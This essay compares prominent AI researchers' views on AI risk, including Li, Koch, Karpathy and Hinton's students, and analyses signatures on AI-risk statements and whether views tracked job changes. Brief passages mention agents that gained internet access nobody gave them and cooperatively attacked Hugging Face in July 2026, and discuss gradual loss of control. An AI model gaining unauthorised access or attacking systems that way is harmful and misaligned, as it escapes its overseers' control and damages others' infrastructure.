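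After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, Li told an audience that punishing a car engineer because someone misuses a car won't make cars safer. She preferred seat belts and speed limits. Her argument is similar to Ng's point about the hammer, but the car is an awkward example for her side because the law requires manufacturers to fit seat belts and holds them liable if the brakes fail.

Newsom then asked Li to help write something better. She led a working group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

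Li and her colleagues wrote in the report that policy should also address risks that nobody has observed yet, which suggests that Li doesn't simply think present harms should come first. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They weren't sure that the people who warn of the most extreme AI risks are right, but wrote that if they are, doing nothing now could be extremely harmful.

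The report recommends that companies publish more about their safety practices, let outsiders test their models, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It uses the tobacco industry as a warning, since cigarette companies knew smoking was harmful long before the public did. California's legislature followed several of these recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

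Li's opposition to SB 1047 is compatible with her work on the report. Someone who thinks a house fire unlikely can still want a smoke alarm, because it is cheap, and oppose a rule that makes the builder pay for every fire. Similarly, Li could think extinction overhyped and still want companies to report incidents. But three people led the working group and others helped write the text, so we can't attribute every sentence to her. In February 2025, a month before the first draft, she had called for AI policy based on "science, not science fiction".

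Her statements since then have mostly been about other subjects. The tim.blog show notes for her December 2025 appearance on Tim Ferriss's podcast describe her as a "pragmatic optimist" who thinks both utopians and doomsayers are wrong. In *Fei-Fei Li*, a 2026 interview in Scientific American, she calls the pace of technical change "just breathtaking" and says that AI has completely disrupted software engineering. She worries there that computing power, data and talented people are all moving to private companies while federal spending on science stands still, and she doesn't mention extinction.

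### What Li learned at Caltech

Perona and Koch taught Li to study human vision alongside machine vision. In 2002, the three of them and Rufin VanRullen published an experiment on how much attention people need to recognise a scene. Volunteers looked at the centre of a screen, where several letters appeared, and had to say whether the letters were all the same. Meanwhile, a photograph flashed at the side for 27 milliseconds, and they also had to say whether it showed an animal.

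They did almost as well as when they could concentrate on the photograph alone. But when they had to tell a rotated T from a rotated L at the side of the screen, they did little better than guessing. So people can recognise an animal in a busy photograph with hardly any attention, but they need a lot of it to tell two simple shapes apart, even though that task looks simple to an engineer.

Li also worked on machines that learn the way people do. With Perona and Rob Fergus, she built a program that used what it had learned from familiar kinds of object to learn a new kind from one to five pictures. ImageNet took almost the opposite approach, using millions of pictures, but it also drew on psychology. Irving Biederman had estimated that people can recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object, and Li wanted machines to recognise a comparable variety.

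None of this implies a view on extinction. In her interviews with MIT Technology Review and Issues in Science and Technology, Li doesn't credit either supervisor with her outlook on risk. In the second, she describes how three decades of caring for an ailing parent led her to work on AI for hospitals and taught her that health care is mostly "people caring for people". That experience may well have made her think of AI as something that should help a nurse, rather than as a rival species.

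Li also distrusts simple stories about teachers and students. She told Ferriss that histories of science focus too much on "single genius", and the show notes summarise her view of science as a "non-linear lineage".

### Perona on bias and fairness

Perona has said little in public about AI risk, and that mainly about fairness. *Kaleidoscope Vision*, Nair's spring 2025 article in Caltech Magazine, describes Perona's research on whether AI models judge people by their faces.

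Testing a model for bias is hard. Suppose you show it photographs of old politicians and young medical school applicants, and it rates the old people as friendlier. It may be responding to their smiles rather than their age, because politicians smile in their official photographs and applicants try to look serious. Perona and his colleagues therefore used AI to generate realistic faces, systematically varying age, gender, race, expression, lighting and pose.

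They gave the faces to CLIP, a widely used model that represents pictures and text as lists of numbers, and measured how close each face came to phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". Black women's faces almost always scored at the extremes. Black women scored as the least competent group when they frowned and the most competent when they smiled.

Perona wants regulation that limits the risks without blocking good uses. He told Nair that engineers can supply statistics, but that society has to decide what is fair through its laws and elected leaders. ISSNAF's *The Future of AI* (2024) summarises a lecture in which he similarly called for engineers and society to work together. He also said in the lecture that AI still struggles to understand causes and to learn from the physical world, which might be a reason to expect slower progress. Neither account includes a view on extinction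 or loss of control, but that isn't evidence that he is a sceptic.

Perona and Li choose to talk about similar things, but the dates don't suggest that she got this from him. Li had been speaking about bias and human-centred AI for years before he gave these interviews, and her former student Timnit Gebru is better known for work on bias than either of them. Vision researchers also encounter bias in their ordinary work, since a camera's failure to recognise some faces well is an obvious defect. Perona and Li could have reached the same concern separately.

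### Koch on superintelligence

Koch took the extreme risks of AI seriously early on. In September 2015 he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a Scientific American article titled *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* He thought human-level AI was still far away, but he knew of no principle that would stop a machine from becoming more intelligent than any person. He expected companies and governments to keep building smarter machines to beat each other.

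He wrote that the danger depends on a machine's goals and not on how smart it is, so even an AI without general intelligence could be dangerous. For example, an AI that maximises investment returns by any means might start a war after betting on the companies that would profit. A military AI connected to nuclear missiles might strike first because more of its country's citizens would die if it waited.

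Koch is right that a stupid machine can cause a disaster if someone connects it to missiles, but that person could also choose not to. Intelligence matters because a more capable system could gain access nobody gave it, as the agents did in July 2026 when they got onto the internet. The danger therefore depends on both a system's goals and its ability to pursue them.

He called it absurd for the book to take for granted that a superintelligence would spread through the universe. But he concluded that people should take Bostrom's basic theory seriously, and that we need a science of intelligence, based on people and their brains, before we can control machines smarter than us.

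In The Wall Street Journal in 2017, Koch argued that technologies to enhance the human brain would be essential to avoid a dystopian future brought about by AI. The science writer John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, describes the idea as using implants to boost our cognitive powers.

I think this is the weakest of Koch's proposals. A new implant needs years of trials and then surgery on each person, while a company can improve an AI model and install it on thousands of computers the same day. Hinton's point about copies applies too, because a thousand people with implants still couldn't average what they had learned. An implant that connects people to a powerful AI might help them keep up with it, but they would then depend on it.

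By 2019 Koch expected human-level machines sooner. In *Proust among the Machines*, Koch (2019) wrote that progress in the coming decades would produce them, and that they would affect humankind's future, "including whether it has one". He is also listed as a signatory of the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which Bengio also signed. Anyone could add a name on the website, so the listing is weaker evidence than his essay, but it is consistent with it.

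### Why an unconscious machine could still be dangerous

Koch also argues that digital computers won't be conscious, however intelligent they become. He relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed with Koch and others. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form a whole with causal power over itself. A number called Φ (phi) measures this, and a system with a Φ of zero feels nothing.

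Under the theory, a circuit whose parts keep affecting one another can have a high Φ, while one whose signals pass through once and never feed back has a Φ of zero, even if both circuits give the same answer to every question. According to Koch, the physical wiring of an ordinary computer has a tiny Φ whatever program is running, even a simulation of a human brain. A computer built physically like a brain could have a higher Φ.

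The theory is controversial. According to its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, which a computer could also do. In 2025 a group of laboratories reported in Nature that some predictions of each theory had failed in tests on 256 people.

Koch compares a simulated mind with a simulated storm, which doesn't get anyone wet. But when a program plans a cyberattack, the plan is real, and a person or another program can carry it out. So Hinton's argument about subgoals still applies to a computer that feels nothing.

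If an AI system were conscious and could suffer, switching it off might be wrong. Koch writes that if the rival theory is correct, computers that match human abilities will push for legal rights, including the right not to be deleted. If he is right that digital computers are not conscious, we could switch them off without wronging them, although we might lose the ability to do so.

His theory also makes a bad outcome worse, because if AI systems replaced us and felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy the world they ran. Sutskever hopes that a superintelligence would find it natural to care about sentient life because it would be sentient itself, but under this theory an AI on ordinary chips wouldn't be sentient.

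### Karpathy's ten years

In October 2025, Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He uses the definition from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He noted that people now usually leave out physical work, and he called this a major concession because he guessed that only 10 to 20% of the economy is work that can be done from home. Comparing his date with Russell's one to four years requires knowing whether each estimate includes physical work.

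He explained his estimate of a decade by asking why companies don't already hire an AI agent in place of an intern. Agents at the time weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult. He based the figure on intuition, after about 15 years of watching other people's predictions. Fortune (2025) also reports his warning that companies were exaggerating what agents could do, and that this might damage the field.

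Karpathy himself underestimated AI progress in a 2012 blog post about a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on the scales while another man weighs himself. He listed what a computer would have to know to see why this is funny, and concluded that the field was very far from it. He suspected that a machine would need years of experience of the world, perhaps with a body. In 2023 OpenAI showed that GPT-4, which had neither a body nor years of experience of the world, could explain visual jokes.

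But in the same interview, Karpathy said the most likely outcome of increasingly autonomous AI is a "gradual loss of control and understanding". He expects people to install AI everywhere, with fewer and fewer of them understanding how it all works.

Patel objected that losing understanding isn't the same as losing control, since a president understands very little of what the government does but still has a lot of power. Karpathy accepted the distinction and said he expected people to lose both. He imagined many AI systems competing, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. Each system might be acting for some person, but society as a whole would no longer get the outcomes it wants.

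For example, suppose every landlord in a city lets an AI set the rent. Each system does what its owner asked, and rents rise citywide though nobody decided they should. A tenant who complains can't find anyone who knows why it happened. No single system has taken over, and switching one off wouldn't help much. The safety measures that Hinton and Bengio discuss mostly address systems that work against their owners, so they might not prevent this at all.

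Karpathy said his scenario was a guess and compared it to a science fiction novel. He imagined rogue systems and others that fight them, a detail that already looks doubtful because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated.

Karpathy and Patel also disagreed about how fast the economy would grow with AI. Karpathy argued that we have been in an intelligence explosion for centuries, because each new tool helps people make the next one. Computers and mobile phones changed a great deal, but he couldn't find the effect of either in the growth figures, which have stayed at about 2% a year. He expected AI to continue the pattern. Patel replied that true AGI would be like adding billions of skilled workers to the planet, and he thought 20% annual growth was possible.

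After ten years, an economy is about 22% larger if it grows 2% a year and about six times as large if it grows 20% a year. Karpathy's historical examples are good, but all of those tools still needed people to use them and to invent the next one. His argument is weakest for a machine that can do both. He told Patel he was willing to change his mind on this.

### Karpathy at Anthropic

In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* reports that he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pre-training. A better Claude could then help build its successor, a feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe in their paper on the intelligence explosion.

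He had already tried this on a small scale. In March he published a program called autoresearch, in which an AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better than before. The agent then tries another change. In about two days it found about 20 improvements, which together cut a larger model's training time by around 11%.

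An 11% saving is useful but far from an intelligence explosion. It fits Karpathy's view that progress is smooth and that Claude helps engineers much as search engines did. But an agent that runs hundreds of experiments while its owner sleeps already does more of a researcher's job than a search engine does, and a frontier lab can run many more of these agents on much larger models.

Karpathy has been less reserved about AI progress since the interview. He said he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December, meaning that he was using the newest models obsessively. When he announced his new job, he wrote that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative". Both remarks suggest that recent progress impressed him, but he didn't give a new date for AGI or comment on risk in either. Whether his view changed with his job depends on the order of events.

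### Li and Karpathy compared

Li and Karpathy differ most on how likely people are to lose control. Li stresses that AI is a tool and that people decide what happens, while Karpathy thinks gradual loss of control is the most likely outcome. They may agree about extinction, which Li considers overhyped and Karpathy didn't predict. Neither has given a probability for it.

Unlike Li, Karpathy has given a date for AGI. Li said in October 2024 that she didn't know what the term means. Both have complained about hype, Karpathy about optimistic forecasts from his own industry and Li mainly about talk of extinction.

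Li and Karpathy have more in common on what to do, since both emphasize education. Li told Issues in Science and Technology that education is critical because people who understand AI will do much better than people who don't. Karpathy started an education company in 2024. He told Patel that he feared a future like the film *WALL-E*, in which machines do everything and people have become helpless, and that he wanted people to go on learning. His aim resembles Koch's plan to help people keep up with machines, though Koch would use surgery rather than teaching. Li has also worked on legislation, while Karpathy isn't known for proposing any.

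Li and Karpathy are both still building AI. Li runs World Labs, which works on models that understand and generate three-dimensional spaces. The company had raised $230 million by October 2024 (Brice, 2024, *'Godmother of AI' wants everyone to have a place in the tech transformation*). Karpathy works on making the most capable language models improve faster. If he is right about gradual loss of control, his work may bring it closer.

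Karpathy's forecasts show little obvious influence from Li. He told Patel that he became interested in deep learning "by chance", because he happened to be near Hinton in Toronto. That makes him unusual among these students, most of whom looked for a teacher who shared their interests. Hinton's influence on him is therefore easier to believe in, but it was on what he studied. Hinton wasn't warning anyone about extinction in those years, and Karpathy told Patel that Hinton's forecast about radiologists had been wrong.

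## Signatures on public statements, counted by teacher

Signed statements are easier to compare than these people's interviews, because everyone who signs agrees to the same words, while each interviewee answered different questions. AI researchers signed four well-known statements about advanced AI between March 2023 and July 2026. Only 2 of the 39 people who did their doctorates with Hinton signed the most famous one, but many people who share his worries did not sign it either.

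### What the four statements ask

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), this didn't mean stopping all AI research or withdrawing products already on the market. Anyone could sign, and tens of thousands did. Bengio was among the early signatories, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and The Decoder also named Russell and three DeepMind researchers.

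The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, and it doesn't propose a policy. The Center wanted to help experts voice a concern that many found awkward to raise and see how many others shared it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that staff checked each signature by email or personal contact.

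In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported more than 1,000 signatories, including Hinton and Bengio. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

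"Pacing the Frontier", a statement for employees of frontier AI companies, was published on 28 July 2026. It urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026) describes these in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports 1,324 signatures, including Sutskever's.

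| Statement | What it asks | Who could sign | Main figures known to have signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for six months | Anyone | Bengio, Russell, Koch |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Experts and public figures | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Sutskever, Goodfellow |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Anyone | Hinton, Bengio, Russell |
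| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Prepare ways to slow AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | Sutskever |

A person could easily sign one of these statements and refuse another. Signers of the October statement asked governments to ban what Sutskever founded his company to build, at least until the two conditions were met. "Pacing the Frontier" would let him keep building it. It also can't be used to compare most teachers with their students, because professors who didn't work for a frontier company couldn't sign it.

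The May 2023 statement is the best of the four for counting signatures because it addresses the danger itself rather than one remedy, and both professors and company employees could sign it.

### Hinton's 39 doctoral students

In this count, a student is anyone Hinton lists as having completed a doctorate under him, and a signatory is anyone whose name was visible on the Center's page in October 2024. The page showed several hundred names and hid the rest behind a "Show More" button, so the count is a minimum.

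The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students* lists 38 names, from 1987 to 2016. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) adds Jimmy Ba, who finished in 2018. That makes 39, although the CV gives the total as 37.

Two of the 39, Sutskever and Simon Osindero, are on the list. Osindero was then a principal scientist at DeepMind. In 2006 he wrote a paper with Hinton and Yee Whye Teh on a faster way to train deep networks, which helped revive interest in them. Teh, who was also Hinton's doctoral student, isn't on the list.

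Only about 5% of Hinton's students signed (two of 39), but most other AI researchers didn't sign either. If 1% of comparable researchers signed, a random group of 39 would include at least two signatories about 6% of the time, so Hinton's students would look unusually worried. If 3% signed, it would happen about a third of the time, so two signatures would be unremarkable. Nobody knows the right percentage, partly because it isn't clear who is comparable. Some of Hinton's students are famous, so the Center had more reason to approach them. Others left the field long ago, such as Peter Brown, who finished in 1987 and went on to run the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies.

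More of Hinton's colleagues than his students are on the list. Besides Hinton, 14 signatories list a position at the University of Toronto, including six who name his department, computer science. None of the 14 did a doctorate with him. One of them, Roger Grosse, is probably the colleague Hinton mentioned when describing the people who encouraged him to speak out.

In one stretch of the list, nine of eleven consecutive signatories work at Toronto, including a mathematician and a specialist in international relations. Someone at the university may have passed the statement around, or the Center may have sorted the names that way. If the statement was passed around, a researcher's chance of signing depended partly on their contacts, and a student who had moved to another city might never have received it.

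### Students of the other teachers

The next table adds the other four teachers. Only Hinton's row is a complete list of doctoral graduates. The other rows contain people who are well known or have already been mentioned in connection with these teachers, and they include both doctoral students and postdocs. Bengio's row contains the eight people listed as notable students in an old copy of his Wikipedia entry.

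| Teacher | Former students and postdocs checked | On the May 2023 list | Not on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 39 doctorates, and LeCun as a postdoc | 2 (Sutskever, Osindero) | 38 |
| Bengio | 8 notable students | 1 (Goodfellow) | 7 |
| Jordan | Ng, Eric Xing and Percy Liang; Bengio and Robert Jacobs as postdocs | 1 (Bengio) | 4 |
| Ng | Pieter Abbeel; Sutskever as a postdoc | 1 (Sutskever) | 1 |
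| Li | Karpathy, Timnit Gebru and Olga Russakovsky | 0 | 3 |

These numbers are not a reliable way to rank the teachers. Ng's students appear the most worried, at 50%, but that is one of two students, Sutskever, who spent about two months in his group. The table includes only three of the about 80 graduate students Jordan has trained.

Bengio's count also depends on small changes to the rule. David Krueger signed the statement, but he isn't in the table because Bengio supervised only his master's degree and he isn't listed in the Wikipedia entry. Including him would double Bengio's number of signatories. Aaron Courville is listed in the entry, though he helped to supervise Goodfellow and is better described as Bengio's colleague.

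The last column counts people whose names are missing from the statement, whether or not they refused to sign it. Ng clearly disagreed, because he publicly rejected the statement. For most of the others, the list doesn't show whether they thought the statement was wrong or just never got round to signing it. Looking only at people who have spoken publicly about AI risk doesn't help, because those with strong opinions are more likely to speak.

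### Karpathy and Gebru, Bengio and Ng

Gebru and Karpathy both did their doctorates with Li, within a few years of each other, and neither is on the May 2023 list of signatories. They have very different concerns about AI.

Gebru became known for work on bias. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female. The programs misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst one misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women. She then helped lead an AI ethics team at Google. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she wrote with Emily Bender and others about the dangers of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

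The pause letter of March 2023 cited that paper as support. Within days, Gebru, Bender and two of their coauthors objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and spreading synthetic text and images. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and label what their models produce. They blamed the harms on the people and companies that use AI.

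Karpathy expects gradual loss of control to be the most likely outcome, even if every system has an owner who benefits from it. Li is much closer to Gebru, since both emphasise present harms and human responsibility, but Gebru is far more hostile to the big AI companies. Counting signatures gives the same result for all three, despite these differences.

Jordan's group produced a sharper split, between Bengio, who signed the first three statements, and Ng. Bengio spent one year there and Ng about six, so if Jordan had passed on a view of catastrophe, we would expect it to be stronger in Ng. Ng's view is closer to Jordan's, but two students are too few to show that longer training makes students more like their teacher, and Bengio and Ng differ in many other ways.

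Ng's student Abbeel isn't on the May 2023 list, but a year later he and 24 co-authors, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in Science. The paper warned that reckless development could end in human extinction, and called on large AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. Counting only signatures on the May 2023 list would therefore group Abbeel with Ng, even though he has publicly supported the case that Ng dismisses.

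He is not unusual, since ten of the paper's 25 authors are missing from the displayed names. All 25 cared enough about extreme AI risks to help write a paper on them, so the list probably misses an even larger share of researchers who are worried but don't write about it. This is the best reason not to conclude much from the absence of 37 of Hinton's students.

### What seven pairs can show

Suppose someone ignores the signatures and instead uses everything these people have said to classify each of them as "worried" or "unworried" about an AI catastrophe. They compare seven teacher-student pairs, in which four of the teachers and four of the students are worried. How many pairs would have to match before we concluded that teachers influence their students' views?

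If a student's view had nothing to do with the teacher's, the four "worried" and three "unworried" student views would be matched to the seven teachers at random. The four "worried" views could then fall to any four of the seven teachers, which gives 35 equally likely outcomes.

| Pairs that match | Ways it can happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.11 |

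The number of mismatches is always even, because for every worried card that goes to an unworried teacher, an unworried card must go to a worried teacher.

A perfect match would happen by chance only 1 time in 35, or about 0.03. Many researchers take results below 0.05 seriously. But suppose two students differ from their teachers, one an unworried student of a worried teacher and the other a worried student of an unworried teacher. Five pairs still match, but chance would produce at least that much agreement in 13 of the 35 cases (12 with five matches and 1 with seven), or about 0.37.

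The result can also change with how we classify one person. Suppose all seven pairs match, and one worried student is someone like Goodfellow, whose only clear statement about extinction is a signature. A stricter reader might not accept a signature as enough and move him to "unworried", which leaves three worried students and six matching pairs. The probability of that happening by chance is 4 in 35, or about 0.11.

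The real pairs are a bigger problem than the hypothetical ones because some people appear in more than one pair. Ng is in two of the seven ties that people usually mean when they discuss these families, as Jordan's student and as Russell's coauthor. Jordan isn't worried about extinction and Russell is, so Ng must agree with exactly one of them, whatever he thinks.

Li also had two supervisors, Koch, who is worried, and Perona, who hasn't said whether he is. If we count Perona as unworried, Li has to agree with exactly one of them. These four ties then always produce two matches, so at most five of the seven ties can match, and the perfect result that would have impressed us is impossible.

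That leaves Hinton and Sutskever, Bengio and Goodfellow, and Li and Karpathy. If each pair had an even chance of matching, all three would match one time in eight. These pairs aren't fully separate from the rest, because Li is in three of the seven ties. If someone counted her as worried because of her work on the California report, she would agree with Koch instead of Perona, and her match with Karpathy could change too.

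A useful test would need many more people and no repeats. With 20 separate pairs, each with an even chance of matching, 15 or more would match by luck only about 2% of the time. Hinton's 39 students would be enough people, but they all have the same teacher. Testing whether teachers matter would require comparing students of many teachers, including teachers who aren't famous for their opinions about AI. Researchers would also have to ask every student the same question, since most have never signed anything.

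### Employers and the reasons for signing

Hinton didn't sign the pause letter in March 2023, when he was still at Google. He told the New York Times when he left that he hadn't wanted to criticise the company publicly until he had resigned. That May he gave CNN another reason, which was that if people in America stopped working on AI, people in China wouldn't. Neither reason was a lack of concern, so a count based only on that letter would misclassify the most famous of the worried teachers.

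Employers can also make signing easier. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May 2023 statement, so their employees could sign without contradicting their bosses, and dozens did. The Center pointed out in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed. LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and had once been a postdoc in Hinton's group (University of Toronto, *Six degrees of separation*), is not on the list. A comparison of signatures from OpenAI's and Meta's staff might therefore reflect their managers' views.

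The same problem affects "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI issued a statement in support, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore agreeing with company policy. The signature may still be sincere, but it is weaker evidence of the signer's views than one that could get them fired. The three DeepMind researchers who signed the pause letter in 2023 took a greater risk, since they were asking their own employer to stop.

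People also sign the same statement for different reasons. One engineer might sign "Pacing the Frontier" because she thinks AI is already moving too fast and this is the strongest statement her colleagues will accept. Another might expect that nobody will ever need to slow down, but think it sensible to have the option. The second engineer wouldn't have signed a call for an immediate slowdown.

Signatories can also agree with non-signatories about policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar signed the extinction statement in 2023. He later led the California working group with Li, who isn't on the list, and they both put their names to the same report. A legislator would learn more about what Cuéllar and Li would support from the report than from the list.

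Finally, the Center for AI Safety's list records who was willing to sign in 2023, and it may not reflect whether someone has since stopped or started worrying. In January 2026 it still included Sutskever and Goodfellow, but it described Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI, a job he had left in May 2024.

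## Whether views changed before or after changes of job

Hinton and Bengio both said in 2023 that they had changed their minds about how close the danger from AI is. Neither had just taken a new job. Hinton was still working at Google when he first said he had changed his mind, and Bengio was at the university where he had taught for thirty years.

### The order for each person

The table gives each person's first clear public answer on whether AI could cause a catastrophe such as extinction or loss of control. A signature on the May 2023 extinction statement counts as an answer.

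| Person | Main posts | First clear statement | Later change | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | University of Toronto; Google 2013–2023 | November 2015: people may not control smarter machines, but these are decades away | March 2023: perhaps 20 years or less | Changed before leaving Google |
| Sutskever | Google 2013–2015; OpenAI 2015–2024; SSI from 2024 | 2019: advanced AI may treat people as people treat animals | November 2025: more weight on gradual release | After joining OpenAI, before SSI |
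| Bengio | Université de Montréal from 1993; LawZero from 2025 | Spring 2023: alarmed | January 2026: more hopeful about a technical solution | Alarm before LawZero, hope after |
| Goodfellow | Google 2014; OpenAI 2016; Google 2017; Apple 2019; DeepMind from 2022 | May 2023: signature | None known | Unknown |
| Ng | Stanford; Google Brain 2011; Coursera 2012; Baidu 2014–2017; DeepLearning.AI from 2017; AI Fund from 2018 | March 2015: like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | None | After joining Baidu, before DeepLearning.AI and AI Fund |
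| Li | Stanford from 2009; Google Cloud 2017–2018; World Labs from 2024 | November 2023: less worried about extinction than Hinton | June 2025: co-led a report that takes unobserved risks seriously | After Google Cloud, before World Labs |
| Karpathy | OpenAI 2015–2017; Tesla 2017–2022; OpenAI 2023–2024; own company 2024; Anthropic from 2026 | October 2025: gradual loss of control is the likeliest outcome | None known | After OpenAI and Tesla, before Anthropic |

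Six of the seven stated a view before taking their latest job, so they can't have got it there. The exception is Goodfellow, who signed the statement less than a year after joining DeepMind. He may have held the same view for years, since he says he worried about the misuse of AI as a teenager.

Whether someone's views changed before or after a change of job depends on which job you pick, because someone who has had five jobs will nearly always have spoken after some of them and before others. Everyone except Bengio had worked at Google, OpenAI or Baidu before making their first statement in the table.

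### What people see, may say and stand to gain

A job can change what someone knows about AI, since researchers inside a company may use a model months before the public does. If this early access affects their views, insiders should change their minds first, and outsiders should follow once the model comes out.

Hinton is the obvious person to check, because he worked at Google while it was developing PaLM, which outsiders couldn't use until 2023. The answer depends on when he changed his mind, to within a few months. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* reprints a New York Times article of 1 May 2023, which says his view changed "last year", possibly before ChatGPT came out. It also reprints an interview from the same week, in which Hinton says he changed his mind over the last few months, partly because of GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use. The University of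 Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports that he named both ChatGPT and PaLM in a talk that October. Bengio had no access to Google's models and changed his mind at about the same time, so working at Google probably gave Hinton a head start of some months at most.

Karpathy may provide a better test. He was working for himself when he said that AGI was about a decade away, and he now works on Anthropic's training runs. If he predicts that AGI will arrive much sooner while outsiders who shared his estimate don't change theirs, something he saw at Anthropic may have changed his mind.

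A job can also limit what people say. If it does, their public statements should become stronger as soon as they leave, without new evidence, and should match what they had already said in private. On the day his departure became public, Hinton wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. Manual do Usuário, a Brazilian technology site, reproduces the post.

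His interviews fit this explanation fairly well. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that he shared the concern about its dangers "a bit". In early May he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, but he also told CNN it wasn't clear that people could solve the problem at all, and MIT Technology Review that humanity might be just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. His language had become much stronger in those five weeks, although his timeline had hardly changed. However, the interviewers had asked him different questions.

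In May 2024, the week Sutskever left OpenAI, Vox reported that the company had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. What Sutskever agreed to is not public, so his silence about OpenAI's safety work is weak evidence of his opinion of it.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had spent three years on pre-training, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) gives the text. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger published his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction while still working at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff can evidently publish such a high estimate and keep their jobs, at least when the chief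 executive says similar things. Accusing the company of irresponsibility may be harder for someone who still works there. A better test of how freely staff can speak would be an employee who publicly contradicts the management about the risk itself.

Finally, people may benefit financially from holding a view. Employees own shares, founders need customers and non-profits need donors. If this explains someone's view, the view should change soon after their financial interest does, and in the direction that benefits them. People with the same evidence but no such interest shouldn't change their views.

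None of the seven has clearly done this. Bengio was alarmed two years before he had a non-profit to fund, and Sutskever described the danger five years before he founded SSI. Bengio's later optimism is the nearest case, because it was about the approach that LawZero exists to develop, and he expressed it about seven months after launching LawZero. But he had also spent those months working on the approach, and may have found it better than he expected.

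### Ng and Hinton on motives

In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies didn't want to compete with open-source models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He particularly disliked proposals to license AI, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). In New Delhi three years later, according to NDTV Profit, he said that fear gets companies publicity, persuades investors that their technology must be powerful, and helps them lobby for rules against free models that would undercut them.

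Hinton replied on X that Ng was alleging a big-tech conspiracy, and that his own case didn't fit because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Ng's newsletter had reported this reason when Hinton left, in *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*.

Hinton's reply shows that someone can issue these warnings without a company to promote. It doesn't show that the companies are sincere, because they can exploit a fear that a retired professor honestly holds. LeCun made roughly this point to Hinton in the same exchange, writing that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open-source code (Business Insider, *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023). LeCun also told readers that he hadn't used the word "lying", and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, though he thought they were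 wrong.

Ng's charge doesn't require a conspiracy either, because companies that each see the same advantage will behave alike without discussing it. When Ng repeated the charge in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Constantin wrote that The Next Web had found people imitating one another and no sign of coordination.

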